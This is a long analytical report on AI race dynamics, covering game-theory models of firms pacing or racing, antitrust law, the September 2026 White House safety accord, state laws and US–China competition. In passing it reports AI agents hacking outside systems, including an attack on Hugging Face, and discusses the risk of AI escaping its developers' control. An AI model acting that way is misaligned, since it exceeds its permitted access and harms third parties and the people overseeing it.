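| Between the two limits | 0.05 to 0.10 | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 0.10 | Only pacing |

Faster safety research makes pacing easier because the firms can then advance quickly without danger. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the two limits fall to 0.02 and 0.04.

The firms in this model have several advantages over real ones. They know exactly where the threshold is, whereas Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak to prevent disputes over which models are too dangerous. There are only two of them, and the threshold keeps rising whether or not they pay for safety research. The model shows that companies could slow down together out of self-interest, but it is unknown whether the present hazard is high enough to make them do so.

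### Hidden progress and outside evaluators

AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so rivals learn of a breakthrough late. Fudenberg and Koh therefore added a delay of L years before a firm's progress becomes public and starts to affect profits and risk. A firm can use that time to race in secret. By the time its rival finds out and starts racing too, the first firm has a lead that it will keep.

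With the numbers above, their formula gives the longest delay at which pacing can still be an equilibrium:

| Hazard | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 0.051 | 2.4 months |
| 0.055 | 1 year |
| 0.06 | 2.1 years |
| 0.08 | 8.2 years |
| 0.10 or more | No limit |

The exact times depend on invented growth rates, but they show that when pacing is only slightly better than racing, even a short period of secrecy can ruin it. Below 0.05, openness does not help, because the firms would rather race anyway. With any delay, mutual racing remains possible even at a very high hazard. Secrecy gave the Soviet Union the same kind of head start when it ended the nuclear testing moratorium in 1961.

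Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators inside each company could shorten the delay. This is the part of Amodei's plan that Anthropic has begun to carry out, and the White House accord of September 2026 recommends similar steps to the whole industry. But for the deterrent to work, rivals have to learn what the evaluators find, because an evaluator who reports only to the company gives rivals no more reason to trust that company.

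These results seem to conflict with those of Armstrong and colleagues, whose model was more dangerous when teams knew each other's capability. The models differ mainly in timing. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once and cannot react afterwards, so they can use information about a rival only to judge how close the race is. A team that learns it is slightly behind chooses a lower safety level to get ahead. Fudenberg and Koh's firms watch each other throughout and can punish a rival that speeds up, so the same information discourages racing.

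Companies bound by an agreement mainly need to know that their rivals are keeping to it, not how good their rivals' models are. If evaluators confirmed that a company was within an agreed limit without publishing its test scores, they might reassure its rivals while putting less pressure on them to catch up.

### The antitrust problem

Even if evaluators could verify a joint slowdown, it might be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and courts normally condemn agreements between competitors to limit output without considering the reasons for them. Courts assume that such agreements make customers pay more and get less. An agreement between AI companies to postpone better models would be very similar.

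Felstead doubts that courts would accept safety as a defence. A society of engineers banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead allows that courts might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who are not party to any sale. But a company's lawyers would still have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple damages.

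The legal risk depends on the design of the pause:

- If each company decides for itself, under public pressure, the risk is low because there is no agreement.
- If each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend. It still has the effect that one company's failed test holds back another's product.
- If the companies sign a formal agreement with each other, the risk is greatest. Promises, inspections and penalties would make the agreement more effective, but they would also help a court to establish that it exists.

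The law thus favours companies that slow down separately, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, even though acting together would probably achieve more. A government could remove the problem by ordering the slowdown itself, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. The government likewise set the halibut fleet's limits.

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance.

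Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for one, and the next day OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that its joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. The plaintiffs argue from this sequence that the companies went ahead although they knew the legal risk. Their statements show a shared wish to slow down, but less clearly an agreement to do so, since none of the four had publicly promised the others any particular speed.

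Some proposals would give the companies more legal protection. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a July bill from Senators Banks and Schiff that would let AI companies share information about threats. As described, the bill would not cover an agreement on the pace of development. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Evan Miller says he thinks companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

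### Would a slowdown protect the leading companies?

That accusation reflects a worry about regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to serve themselves instead of the public. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* made this charge against proposals that Amodei had published earlier in the year. It argued that letting the government block models that failed safety tests could shut out developers who let anyone download their models. It compared this to established drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that makers of cheap generic drugs could never enter the market.

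Karpf argued that all of Amodei's September proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was already ahead and already used many of the practices it wanted the government to require. He also doubted that the evaluators would be independent. Banks admit supervisors because the government requires them to, whereas Anthropic could withdraw its invitation. Evaluators working beside much better-paid Anthropic employees might also hope to be hired by the company they were checking.

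The companies answer that they have made sacrifices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. OpenAI said it would not sell shares to the public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Amodei also wants a law requiring evaluators at every frontier company. This would address Karpf's point about withdrawing the invitation but leave open who should pay the evaluators.

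Two of Amodei's other positions are hard to explain as self-protection, because companies seeking favourable rules for themselves would normally oppose both. In passages quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that states should be free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and that a company that follows the rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

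But the critics' argument does not depend on Amodei being insincere. He wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Rivals have good reason to accept a slowdown on those terms, but customers and newcomers might distrust it for the same reason. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, both firms earn more by pacing together, and the model leaves out the customers who would wait longer for better products.

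The rules of a slowdown would determine how much it protected the leaders. Audits and tests cost a small company more in proportion to its sales, so requiring them of everyone would favour large companies. A waiting period that covers only models more capable than any before would restrain the leaders and let others catch up. Under Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, a firm that is behind similarly keeps racing until it draws level. An agreement that fixed each company's place in the race would reward those already in front, as the free halibut shares did.

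## The White House accord of September 2026: audits without a limit on speed

On 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei published his plan for pacing, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump ordered federal agencies the same day to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Five of the companies, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, develop AI models. The sixth, Nvidia, makes most of its money from the chips they use. OpenAI's second training pause was still in force when it signed.

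### Four layers of control

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes what each company training and deploying frontier models agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. These cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems they were not meant to enter.
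2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

The accord's board committee could be useful because it would give directors a way to hear about internal warnings even if executives dismissed them. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

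But the accord sets no penalties, does not require companies to publish the audits, and does not limit how fast they develop AI. It also names no auditors (Human Resources Director, *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too*, 2026). If each company chooses and pays its own auditors, they may face the same pressure as the Boeing employees who certified their employer's aircraft.

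The accord names no enforcer either, although Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. He also suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). He called the accord "morally binding". An overseer could embarrass a company that broke its word, but the accord gives the overseer no power to fine it.

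### The case for self-policing

Trump argued that the complexity of AI models would make them very hard for outsiders to inspect. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that Trump expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misuse AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technical progress had made an earlier set of legislative proposals obsolete and that agreement on new ones was "elusive".

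David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, had warned in June that "an FDA for AI" could cause the United States to lose its lead over China, which he put at only six to nine months. "So really, every month counts," he said, in remarks quoted in Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*.

An advantage of a voluntary accord is that companies can start at once, and under this one's text the four layers could still be made law later. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the accord a positive step in many ways. Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, told NPR that reducing the risks would take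 legal liability, regulation and a change in the "race dynamics" between companies.

Trump's point about complexity is a weak reason to leave enforcement out, because the accord already relies on outside auditors to understand the companies' controls, and a government could hire the same kind of people. Sacks's argument about time is harder to answer, because it applies to any rule that slows American companies but not Chinese ones.

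### State laws with small fines

Three states have gone further than the accord by making some safety duties compulsory. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describe the main duties.

| State | Takes effect | Main duties for large frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days |
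| New York | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois | January 2027 | Have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 |

The Illinois law makes something like the accord's third layer compulsory. None of the duties in the table limits how fast a company can develop AI.

New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, and California can fine one up to $1 million for each violation. The New York law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the smallest of them takes in $1 million in revenue about every 18 hours. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic described how it could reach a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

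By Pigou's test, a charge should match the harm. If a violation raises the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in a million, the expected harm is $1 million, which equals the fine. If it raises the chance by one in a thousand, the expected harm is $1 billion, or 1,000 times the fine.

Legislators designed these fines to make companies publish and report. A company that caused a disaster would also face lawsuits, and OpenAI is already defending a class action over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. But no company could pay for the worst disasters, which is the problem Shavell described. The laws probably do more good by bringing out information than by imposing fines. Even that benefit is under some threat, because Trump signed an order in December 2025 that tried to hold back state AI laws with federal lawsuits and funding cuts (Crowell & Moring, *Executive Order Tries to Thwart “Onerous”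 AI State Regulation*, 2025).

### What another month of delay is worth

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used a model of the AI race to examine whether the accord would slow the companies down. The model covers a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate the engineering of new AI models and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each company divides its computing power among serving customers, making its models more capable, and making them safer. Safety gets a fixed 5 percent. The company chooses what share goes to capability research and keeps that share for the whole period. Its total computing power doubles every six months regardless of this choice.

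A company creates some danger every month it runs a powerful model, and adds more when it trains a stronger one whose properties nobody knows yet. A disaster at any company wipes out what all of them stand to gain. Safety research reduces both dangers from then on. With Gan's numbers, a year of this research cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by 64 percent.

Slowing down therefore has a benefit and a cost. The company reaches each level of capability knowing more about safety, but it also spends more months at each level. The value of a month, V, combines the two. It is the fall in total hazard over the takeoff period when a company slows down just enough to finish one month later:

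V(x) = H′(x) / τ(x)

Here x is the share of computing power used for capability research, and H is the total hazard over the period. H′ is the extra hazard from a small increase in x, and τ is the number of months that the increase saves.

The chance of a disaster is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 percent chance means H is 1.39. If V is 8.3 percent a month, one more month of delay lowers H by 0.083, which reduces the chance of a disaster from 75 to about 73 percent. In the baseline, V shrinks as the companies slow down, because earlier months of delay have already removed much of the danger.

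### The racing condition and the common rule

Suppose N equal companies are racing, and one of them considers finishing a month later.

1. The company's own research accounts for 1/N of the industry's hazard. Its delay lowers the total by V/N, which raises the expected value of its future profits by the same proportion.
2. It has to wait a month longer for those profits, which reduces their value by r, the monthly discount rate.
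3. It is less likely to win the prize of market leadership. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by e^κ, so a larger κ means that being early matters more. A company with a 1/N chance of winning lowers it by about κ(N − 1)/N² when it falls a month behind. If the prize makes up a share π of everything the companies together stand to gain, this costs the company κ(N − 1)π/N of its expected value.
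4. The company stops slowing down when the gain no longer exceeds the two costs, at V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N.

Multiplying both sides by N gives the racing condition:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Now suppose a common rule makes every company finish a month later. The hazard falls by the full V, and nobody's odds of winning change. The only cost is the wait, so the best common rule for the companies slows them until

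V = r

Gan uses three companies, a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, a κ of 0.075 and a prize share of 0.5. The racing condition is then 3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 percent a month. A racing company refuses another month of delay unless that month removes 33 times as much hazard as a common rule would require.

Discounting accounts for 0.25 of the 8.25. Another 0.5 arises because each company counts only a third of the hazard its speed creates. The remaining 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize and is pure business stealing.

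### What happens when one cause of the race goes away

| Situation in the model | V at which companies stop slowing | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 8.3% a month | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each company counts all the hazard from its own research | 2.75% | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
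| A common rule binds all three | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule nearly stops capability research at first. The companies still finish in 69 months because their computing power keeps doubling. By the end, 0.06 percent of their computing power is more than all they had at the start. Investors probably would not keep paying for that growth while progress was so slow, so the 69 months should not be read as a forecast.

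Even the common rule is best only for the companies. It leaves out the people outside the industry who would die in a disaster and the customers who would have to wait for better AI. A government that considered both groups might choose a faster or slower pace.

How much of the danger comes from the contest depends on which change is made first. Ending the contest first cuts the risk from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. If the companies first start counting all the hazard from their own research, the risk falls to 33 percent, and ending the contest after that closes only the last 39 percent of the gap.

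The answers differ because the two causes multiply each other. A company that counts a third of the hazard behaves as if every private reason to hurry were three times as strong, and its largest private reason is the chance of taking the prize. The racing condition can be written as 3 × (0.25 + 2.5). Taking away either the 3 or the 2.5 removes most of the total, so whichever cause is removed first accounts for most of the reduction. Gan averages the results from the two orders of removal and attributes 65 percent of the gap to the contest. That average is a convention. The separate results are more useful to a policymaker because they show that spreading the prize more evenly and making companies answer for the harm they cause would each help a great deal.

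### Why safety audits would not slow the race

The accord does not change any of the terms in the racing condition: the number of companies, their impatience, and how much finishing early improves their odds. In the model, the companies therefore still put half of their computing power into capability research.

Audits might still make the companies take more care. Gan tested this by imposing a larger safety share on all three:

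| Computing power for safety | Racing companies' capability research | Chance of disaster when racing | Chance under a common rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 10% | 59% | 68% | 5% |
| 25% | 75% | 54% | 4% |

The companies respond by speeding up. When they know more about safety, less danger remains, so another month of delay reduces it by less and is no longer worth falling behind. In a related test, safety research yields 25 percent more knowledge per month. If the companies kept their old speed, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent, but they raise capability research from 50 to 61 percent, and the risk falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements that Gan tried, faster racing cancels between 26 and 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

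Most of the gain therefore remains. A drop from 75 to 54 percent would be a large improvement, and the accord's audits would be well worth having if they achieved anything close to it. But the accord does not require any company to spend more on safety, and the model cannot be used to tell whether audits would lead companies to do so.

The model may also exaggerate how much the companies would speed up. When safety takes 25 percent of computing power and capability research takes 75, none is left to serve customers. This doesn't reduce profits in Gan's model because he leaves out current sales. Real companies need that revenue and would probably keep more computing power for customers.

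### One company that slows down alone

If one company cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls to 57 percent, about a quarter of the improvement that a common rule would bring. The rivals slow down because each now has roughly an even chance of the prize and less to gain from extra speed. In other versions, where the prize is smaller compared with the companies' other profits, the others speed up when one company slows slightly.

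The careful company finishes about four years after its rivals, and its chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about one in eighty.

A promise by all three companies to slow down together would not hold either. At the slow pace, another month of delay removes 0.25 percent of the hazard, far below the 8.3 percent a racing company demands, so each would gain by speeding up again. Unlike Fudenberg and Koh's firms, Gan's companies choose their speed once and cannot respond to a rival that breaks the promise. The accord could have required real companies to share what auditors find about their speed, which would have made it easier for them to respond.

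### Publishing every finding at once

Gan found one other way to end the race, which is for every company to publish all its capability findings immediately. The companies would then all work from the same research and finish together. Like the halibut quotas, this would remove the reward for being first.

Sharing research also deals with the hazard that companies ignore. When one of three companies does extra research on its own private models, it gets the whole benefit of finishing sooner but bears only a third of the added hazard. When all three share their research, the same extra work brings everyone's finish forward by only a third as much. The company then weighs a third of the benefit against a third of the hazard, which gives V = r, the same condition as the common rule.

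Real publication would fall short of this. A company that published three months late would keep a three-month head start, and could hold back its best work. Foreign rivals could use the findings too. Gan's model also considers only the danger of AI escaping its developers' control, and leaves out people who might use published findings to do harm. That omission matters because publishing the methods behind a model that can help make a biological weapon cannot be undone.

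### Fitted numbers, and the changes that break them

None of the percentages above is an estimate of the real danger. The 18-month takeoff, the 75 percent risk and a 40 percent risk under strict government oversight all come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. Gan used the 40 percent figure to set how effective safety research is. He assumed that racing companies would put half their computing power into capability research and chose κ to produce that result.

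The contest's large role is therefore partly a product of the method. At 50 percent research, a month of delay is worth 8.3 percent. Impatience and the uncounted hazard explain only 0.75 percentage points of that, and Gan attributes the rest to the prize. If companies hurry for some other reason, such as fear of China or a belief that the danger is small, the fitted κ would include that effect too.

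Some changes to the assumptions make the fit impossible or reverse the value of delay:

| Change | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| Takeoff at full speed lasts less than about 13 months | No value of κ makes companies choose 50 percent research |
| The chance of disaster at full speed is below about 12 percent | No value of κ fits, because companies would exceed 50 percent even without a contest |
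| A year's pause at the start would still leave a risk above about 49 percent | No value of κ fits |
| More than about 79 percent of the hazard comes from running models, as opposed to training stronger ones | No value of κ fits |
| Safety research achieves half as much | Gan found no equilibrium in which all three companies choose the same speed |
| Safety research achieves nothing | Delay only adds danger, so even a common rule would not slow companies down |

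The race can persist even when the fit fails. With a 9-month takeoff and the original κ, the companies race even harder and put 95 percent of their computing power into capability research. A 36-month takeoff barely changes the main results.

The size of the danger matters more. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, a common rule lowers it to about 4 percent, and the contest's average share of the gap drops from 65 to 44 percent. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, below the point where the fit fails. Gan replies that his figure should be higher because it assumes a full-speed takeoff. But if company leaders privately believe the risk is as low as those estimates, they might race just as fast even with no prize to win.

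The comparison between the two conditions depends less on these numbers. As long as being early helps a company and a disaster would hurt everyone, a racing company will require a larger safety benefit to justify a month of delay than it would under a common rule, and auditing its safety controls will not change that.

Gan's common rule has to bind every company in the race, and an American law could not bind Chinese ones. Going from 18 to 69 months would add more than four years, several times Sacks's estimate of the American lead. The best rule Gan found that delays the companies by no more than 12 months leaves a 47 percent chance of disaster, and even a 12-month delay is longer than that lead.

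## The United States and China: prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Many opponents of a slowdown think the decisive objection is that China could continue anyway. They argue that if the United States doesn't build superintelligence, China will, and that would be worse.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a blog post from August 2026, quotes two versions of this argument before disputing them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that "being months behind on AGI could mean being permanently left behind". He thought any government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see this, so both sides would be tempted to break a treaty. In 2026, Hunter Ash compared AI with nuclear weapons. A country can own nuclear weapons without using them, and can fire back if attacked. Ash argued that building AGI is the same act as using it, so a country that kept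 a promise not to build it could not retaliate against one that secretly broke the same promise. He thought restraint made sense only if the chance of catastrophe was "well north of 50%".

Other writers add that China would be an unreliable partner. The Washington Examiner's *The world-shattering effects of the US-China AI race* warns the West against believing that it has a "responsible co-pilot". The argument assumes that China is racing and would keep racing if the United States stopped.

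### How hard China is racing

Chinese companies are close behind in AI models. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model that anyone can download, about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. In October the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. The true gap may be larger, since American companies use new models internally before releasing them.

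China is much further behind in computing power. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of the country's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. The best chip the US government lets China buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw few Chinese orders even for that chip, because China was trying to build its own. He thought China was "probably many years behind", though he had an interest in showing that American restrictions were working.

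China's official aims are ambitious but not clearly focused on superintelligence. In 2017 its State Council set the goal of making China a world leader in AI by 2030. The Atlantic Council's *It's time to reckon with the geopolitics of artificial intelligence* describes a strategy that prioritizes applying AI in factories, consumer products, surveillance and the military. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, cite evidence that the United States may care more about building the most advanced models and China more about getting existing ones widely used. A country can get existing models widely used even if its own are a few months behind the most advanced.

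The two governments have also started to talk. In September 2026 they agreed to hold regular discussions of AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Bessent said that Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. Neither agreement limits how fast anyone develops AI, and Bessent insisted that American companies must keep their lead.

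This evidence shows serious competition, but not what China would do if the United States offered to stop. A country that is behind may be more cautious than one level with its rival. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing rival is not very capable, the trailing rival does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

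### A belief that can make itself true

Some sceptics think the idea of a race helps to create one. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the American account may misrepresent China's priorities, and that it undermines cooperation between the two countries. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises the American policy of treating computing power as a choke point that can hold China back.

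American officials' belief that China is racing could reinforce itself through chip restrictions. If they act on it by restricting China's access to chips, China spends more on making its own, and they can take that spending as proof that they were right. A state that overestimates its rival may also put too much into capability and too little into safety, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023).

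The sceptics cannot explain all of China's ambition this way, since its 2017 plan came five years before the United States imposed broad controls on advanced AI chips. But their argument matters if the race is a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, because correcting a false belief about the rival could then slow both sides.

### When mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium

The August 2026 post sets out a simple model to decide which of the two games applies. Two states each choose whether to build superintelligence or hold back. Winning the race is worth W, losing it is worth −W, and a disaster is worth −D to both. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability q. If both build, each has an even chance of winning.

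1. If neither builds, each gets 0.
2. If one state builds alone, it gets (1 − q)W − qD.
3. Holding back is the best reply to a rival that holds back if the payoff from building alone is below 0. That requires qD > (1 − q)W, or q > W/(W + D).
4. If the rival builds, a state that holds back gets −(1 − q)W − qD. A state that builds too gets −qD, because its chances of winning and losing cancel out. Building is then better by (1 − q)W.

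The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when q is below W/(W + D) and a stag hunt when q is above it. Suppose a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, with W at 100 and D at 900. The threshold is then 10 percent, and these are one state's payoffs on either side of it:

| Chance of disaster | Its choice | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Hold back | 0 | −140 |
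| 5% | Build | 50 | −45 |
| 20% | Hold back | 0 | −260 |
| 20% | Build | −100 | −180 |

Ash's figure of 50 percent is the threshold only if a disaster is no worse than winning is good. If a disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent. Nine times as bad is a conservative assumption, according to the post, because a disaster means that humanity loses control of its future and probably dies out. A reader of *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* commented that some leaders might value winning much more. For example, a leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing might see it as a chance to escape death.

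The threshold also does not depend on how bad losing is. But if winning is worth more than losing costs, both states may prefer mutual racing when the risk is very low, like the two developers when speed was worth 5 to each. With losing worth 0 instead of −100, that happens when q is below about 5 percent.

### How much assurance a state needs

A possible equilibrium is not necessarily one that cautious governments would risk. By building, a state always gains (1 − q)W compared with holding back. It adds to the expected cost of disaster, by qD, only if its rival would otherwise have held back. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is the better choice when

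p > (1 − q)W / (qD)

At even odds, p is 0.5 and q must be above 2W/(2W + D), which is about 18 percent if D is nine times W. If q is between 10 and 18 percent, both states would prefer mutual restraint and neither would break it, but a state with no idea what its rival will do should still build.

| Chance of disaster | How sure a state must be that its rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| 5% | No level of confidence is enough |
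| 12% | 81% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 30% | 26% |
| 50% | 11% |

To reflect Aschenbrenner's and Ash's fear of losing, suppose that losing were as bad as a disaster, at −900. Mutual restraint would still be an equilibrium if q was above 10 percent. But a state that thought its rival equally likely to build or hold back would do better to build unless q was above 40 percent. The fear of permanent defeat makes trusting the rival much riskier, but it does not turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma.

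In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion from the assumptions used to justify racing. They argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, racing for it also raises the risks of war between great powers, loss of control of the AI and damage to liberal democracy. They call the result a "trust dilemma".

Abraham and colleagues, who work at RAND, find that the game can be of either kind even if someone is certain to build AGI. Their states choose between careful and accelerated development. Finishing first is worth A, finishing second is worth B, and accelerating imposes an expected cost c on both. A careful state has a chance x, below one half, of beating an accelerating rival. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

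(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

and a stag hunt if c is larger. With invented values of 100 for A, 20 for B and 0.3 for x, the left side is 16. It falls to 8 if the runner-up gets 60, and to 4 if a careful state has a 45 percent chance of winning. Making second place more valuable, or speed less decisive, can therefore make restraint stable without making AI seem any more dangerous.

### The "suicide region"

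*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper that David Tan first posted in December 2025, reaches a much bleaker conclusion from similar payoffs. In its model, two states compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy gets the whole prize if the AGI is safe, and both suffer equally if it is not. With the earlier numbers (a prize of 100, a disaster of −900 and a 20 percent chance of disaster), and leaving aside the cost of development, the first state expects 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 900 = −100. The state that waits gets no prize and expects −0.2 × 900 = −180.

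Each state therefore tries to be first, even though it expects to lose 100 if it succeeds. Tan calls the range in which this happens the "suicide region". With these simplifications, the region begins where q is W/(W + D). The August model becomes a stag hunt at the same point, so the level of danger that makes mutual restraint possible in that model makes states race at a loss in this one.

The models differ in what happens when a state waits. In the August model, its rival may wait too, and then nobody suffers a disaster. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if the first state does not, so a state in his model cannot prevent AGI by waiting. In the table of payoffs for a 20 percent risk, it can choose only from the column in which its rival builds.

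| | August 2026 stag hunt | Suicide region |
|---|---|---|
| If one state waits | Its rival may wait too | Its rival deploys |
| If a disaster would be worse | States need less assurance to hold back | States race at a loss in more situations |
| If a smaller accident makes both states more afraid | They may cross the threshold for restraint | They keep racing |
| Main remedy | Assurance that the rival is holding back | A change in the payoffs |

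The August model suits a treaty better, because each government would offer to stop only if the other did. Tan's model better describes what could happen if one state paused alone and its rival ignored it. His result is a strong argument against relying on one-sided restraint, but a much weaker argument that two states could not agree to stop together, because he assumes the rival will deploy.

Tan suggests changing the payoffs through liability or prize-sharing. Under liability, a state that deployed AGI without a safety certificate could forfeit a deposit worth twice what a disaster would cost one state, since it would harm both. He accepts that nobody could post such a sum. No authority above the United States and China could collect it either. Prize-sharing would not need a deposit, but the winner might break its promise to share, as with a windfall clause.

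Both models also assume, perhaps wrongly, that only the first system can cause a disaster, so a state adds no danger by joining a race its rival has already entered. Suppose instead that each state's system has an independent 20 percent chance of causing a disaster. If both build, the combined risk is 36 percent and each state's expected payoff is −324. A state that holds back while its rival builds can still expect −260, which is better, so the argument that a rival will build anyway would not be a reason to join in. With these payoffs, this holds whenever each system's risk is above about 11 percent.

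### Buying restraint with knowledge

A state that is ahead might also persuade its rival to give up the race by sharing some of its technology. Stafford and Trager (2022) studied this kind of deal in *The IAEA Solution*. They named the paper after the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear power and checks that they are not making bombs.

In their model, each state can pay for research in every period. Research sometimes produces a useful discovery and sometimes causes an accident that harms both states. Any discovery may also turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race and gives the winner a lasting advantage. The deal works as follows:

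1. The laggard stops its own research.
2. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard an older one, so the gap between them stays the same.
3. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, the deal ends and they go back to competing.

The leader gains because it is sure to finish first and faces fewer accidents. The laggard gets a stream of tested technology without paying for research. But each will accept only if the alternative is worse. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, where the stakes are high, the deal works at only one distance:

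| The leader's lead | Would the laggard stop? | Would the leader share? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | No, it has a good chance of overtaking | Yes |
| 2 discoveries | Yes | Yes |
| 3 or more | Yes | No, the laggard is too little of a threat |

They call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when ordinary AI discoveries are valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep doing research. If those discoveries are worth less, a large enough lead always prevents a race, because a laggard that far behind accepts a deal or gives up. If they are worth too much, no deal prevents a race, however large the lead.

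Higher stakes can make the deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm from losing in this example from 4 to 1 per period, the laggard was willing to stop at any distance, but the leader no longer feared a race enough to share anything.

Paying the laggard cash to stop racing can fail where sharing knowledge works. A laggard that takes the money and does no research falls further behind, until the leader no longer needs to pay it. The laggard can foresee this, so it may refuse the deal from the start. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to race again, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

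The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is Stafford and Trager's main historical example. The United States and the Soviet Union first drafted a treaty that would only have barred other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. Many of those countries objected, and the final version promised them help with civilian nuclear technology. About 40 countries could now build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them.

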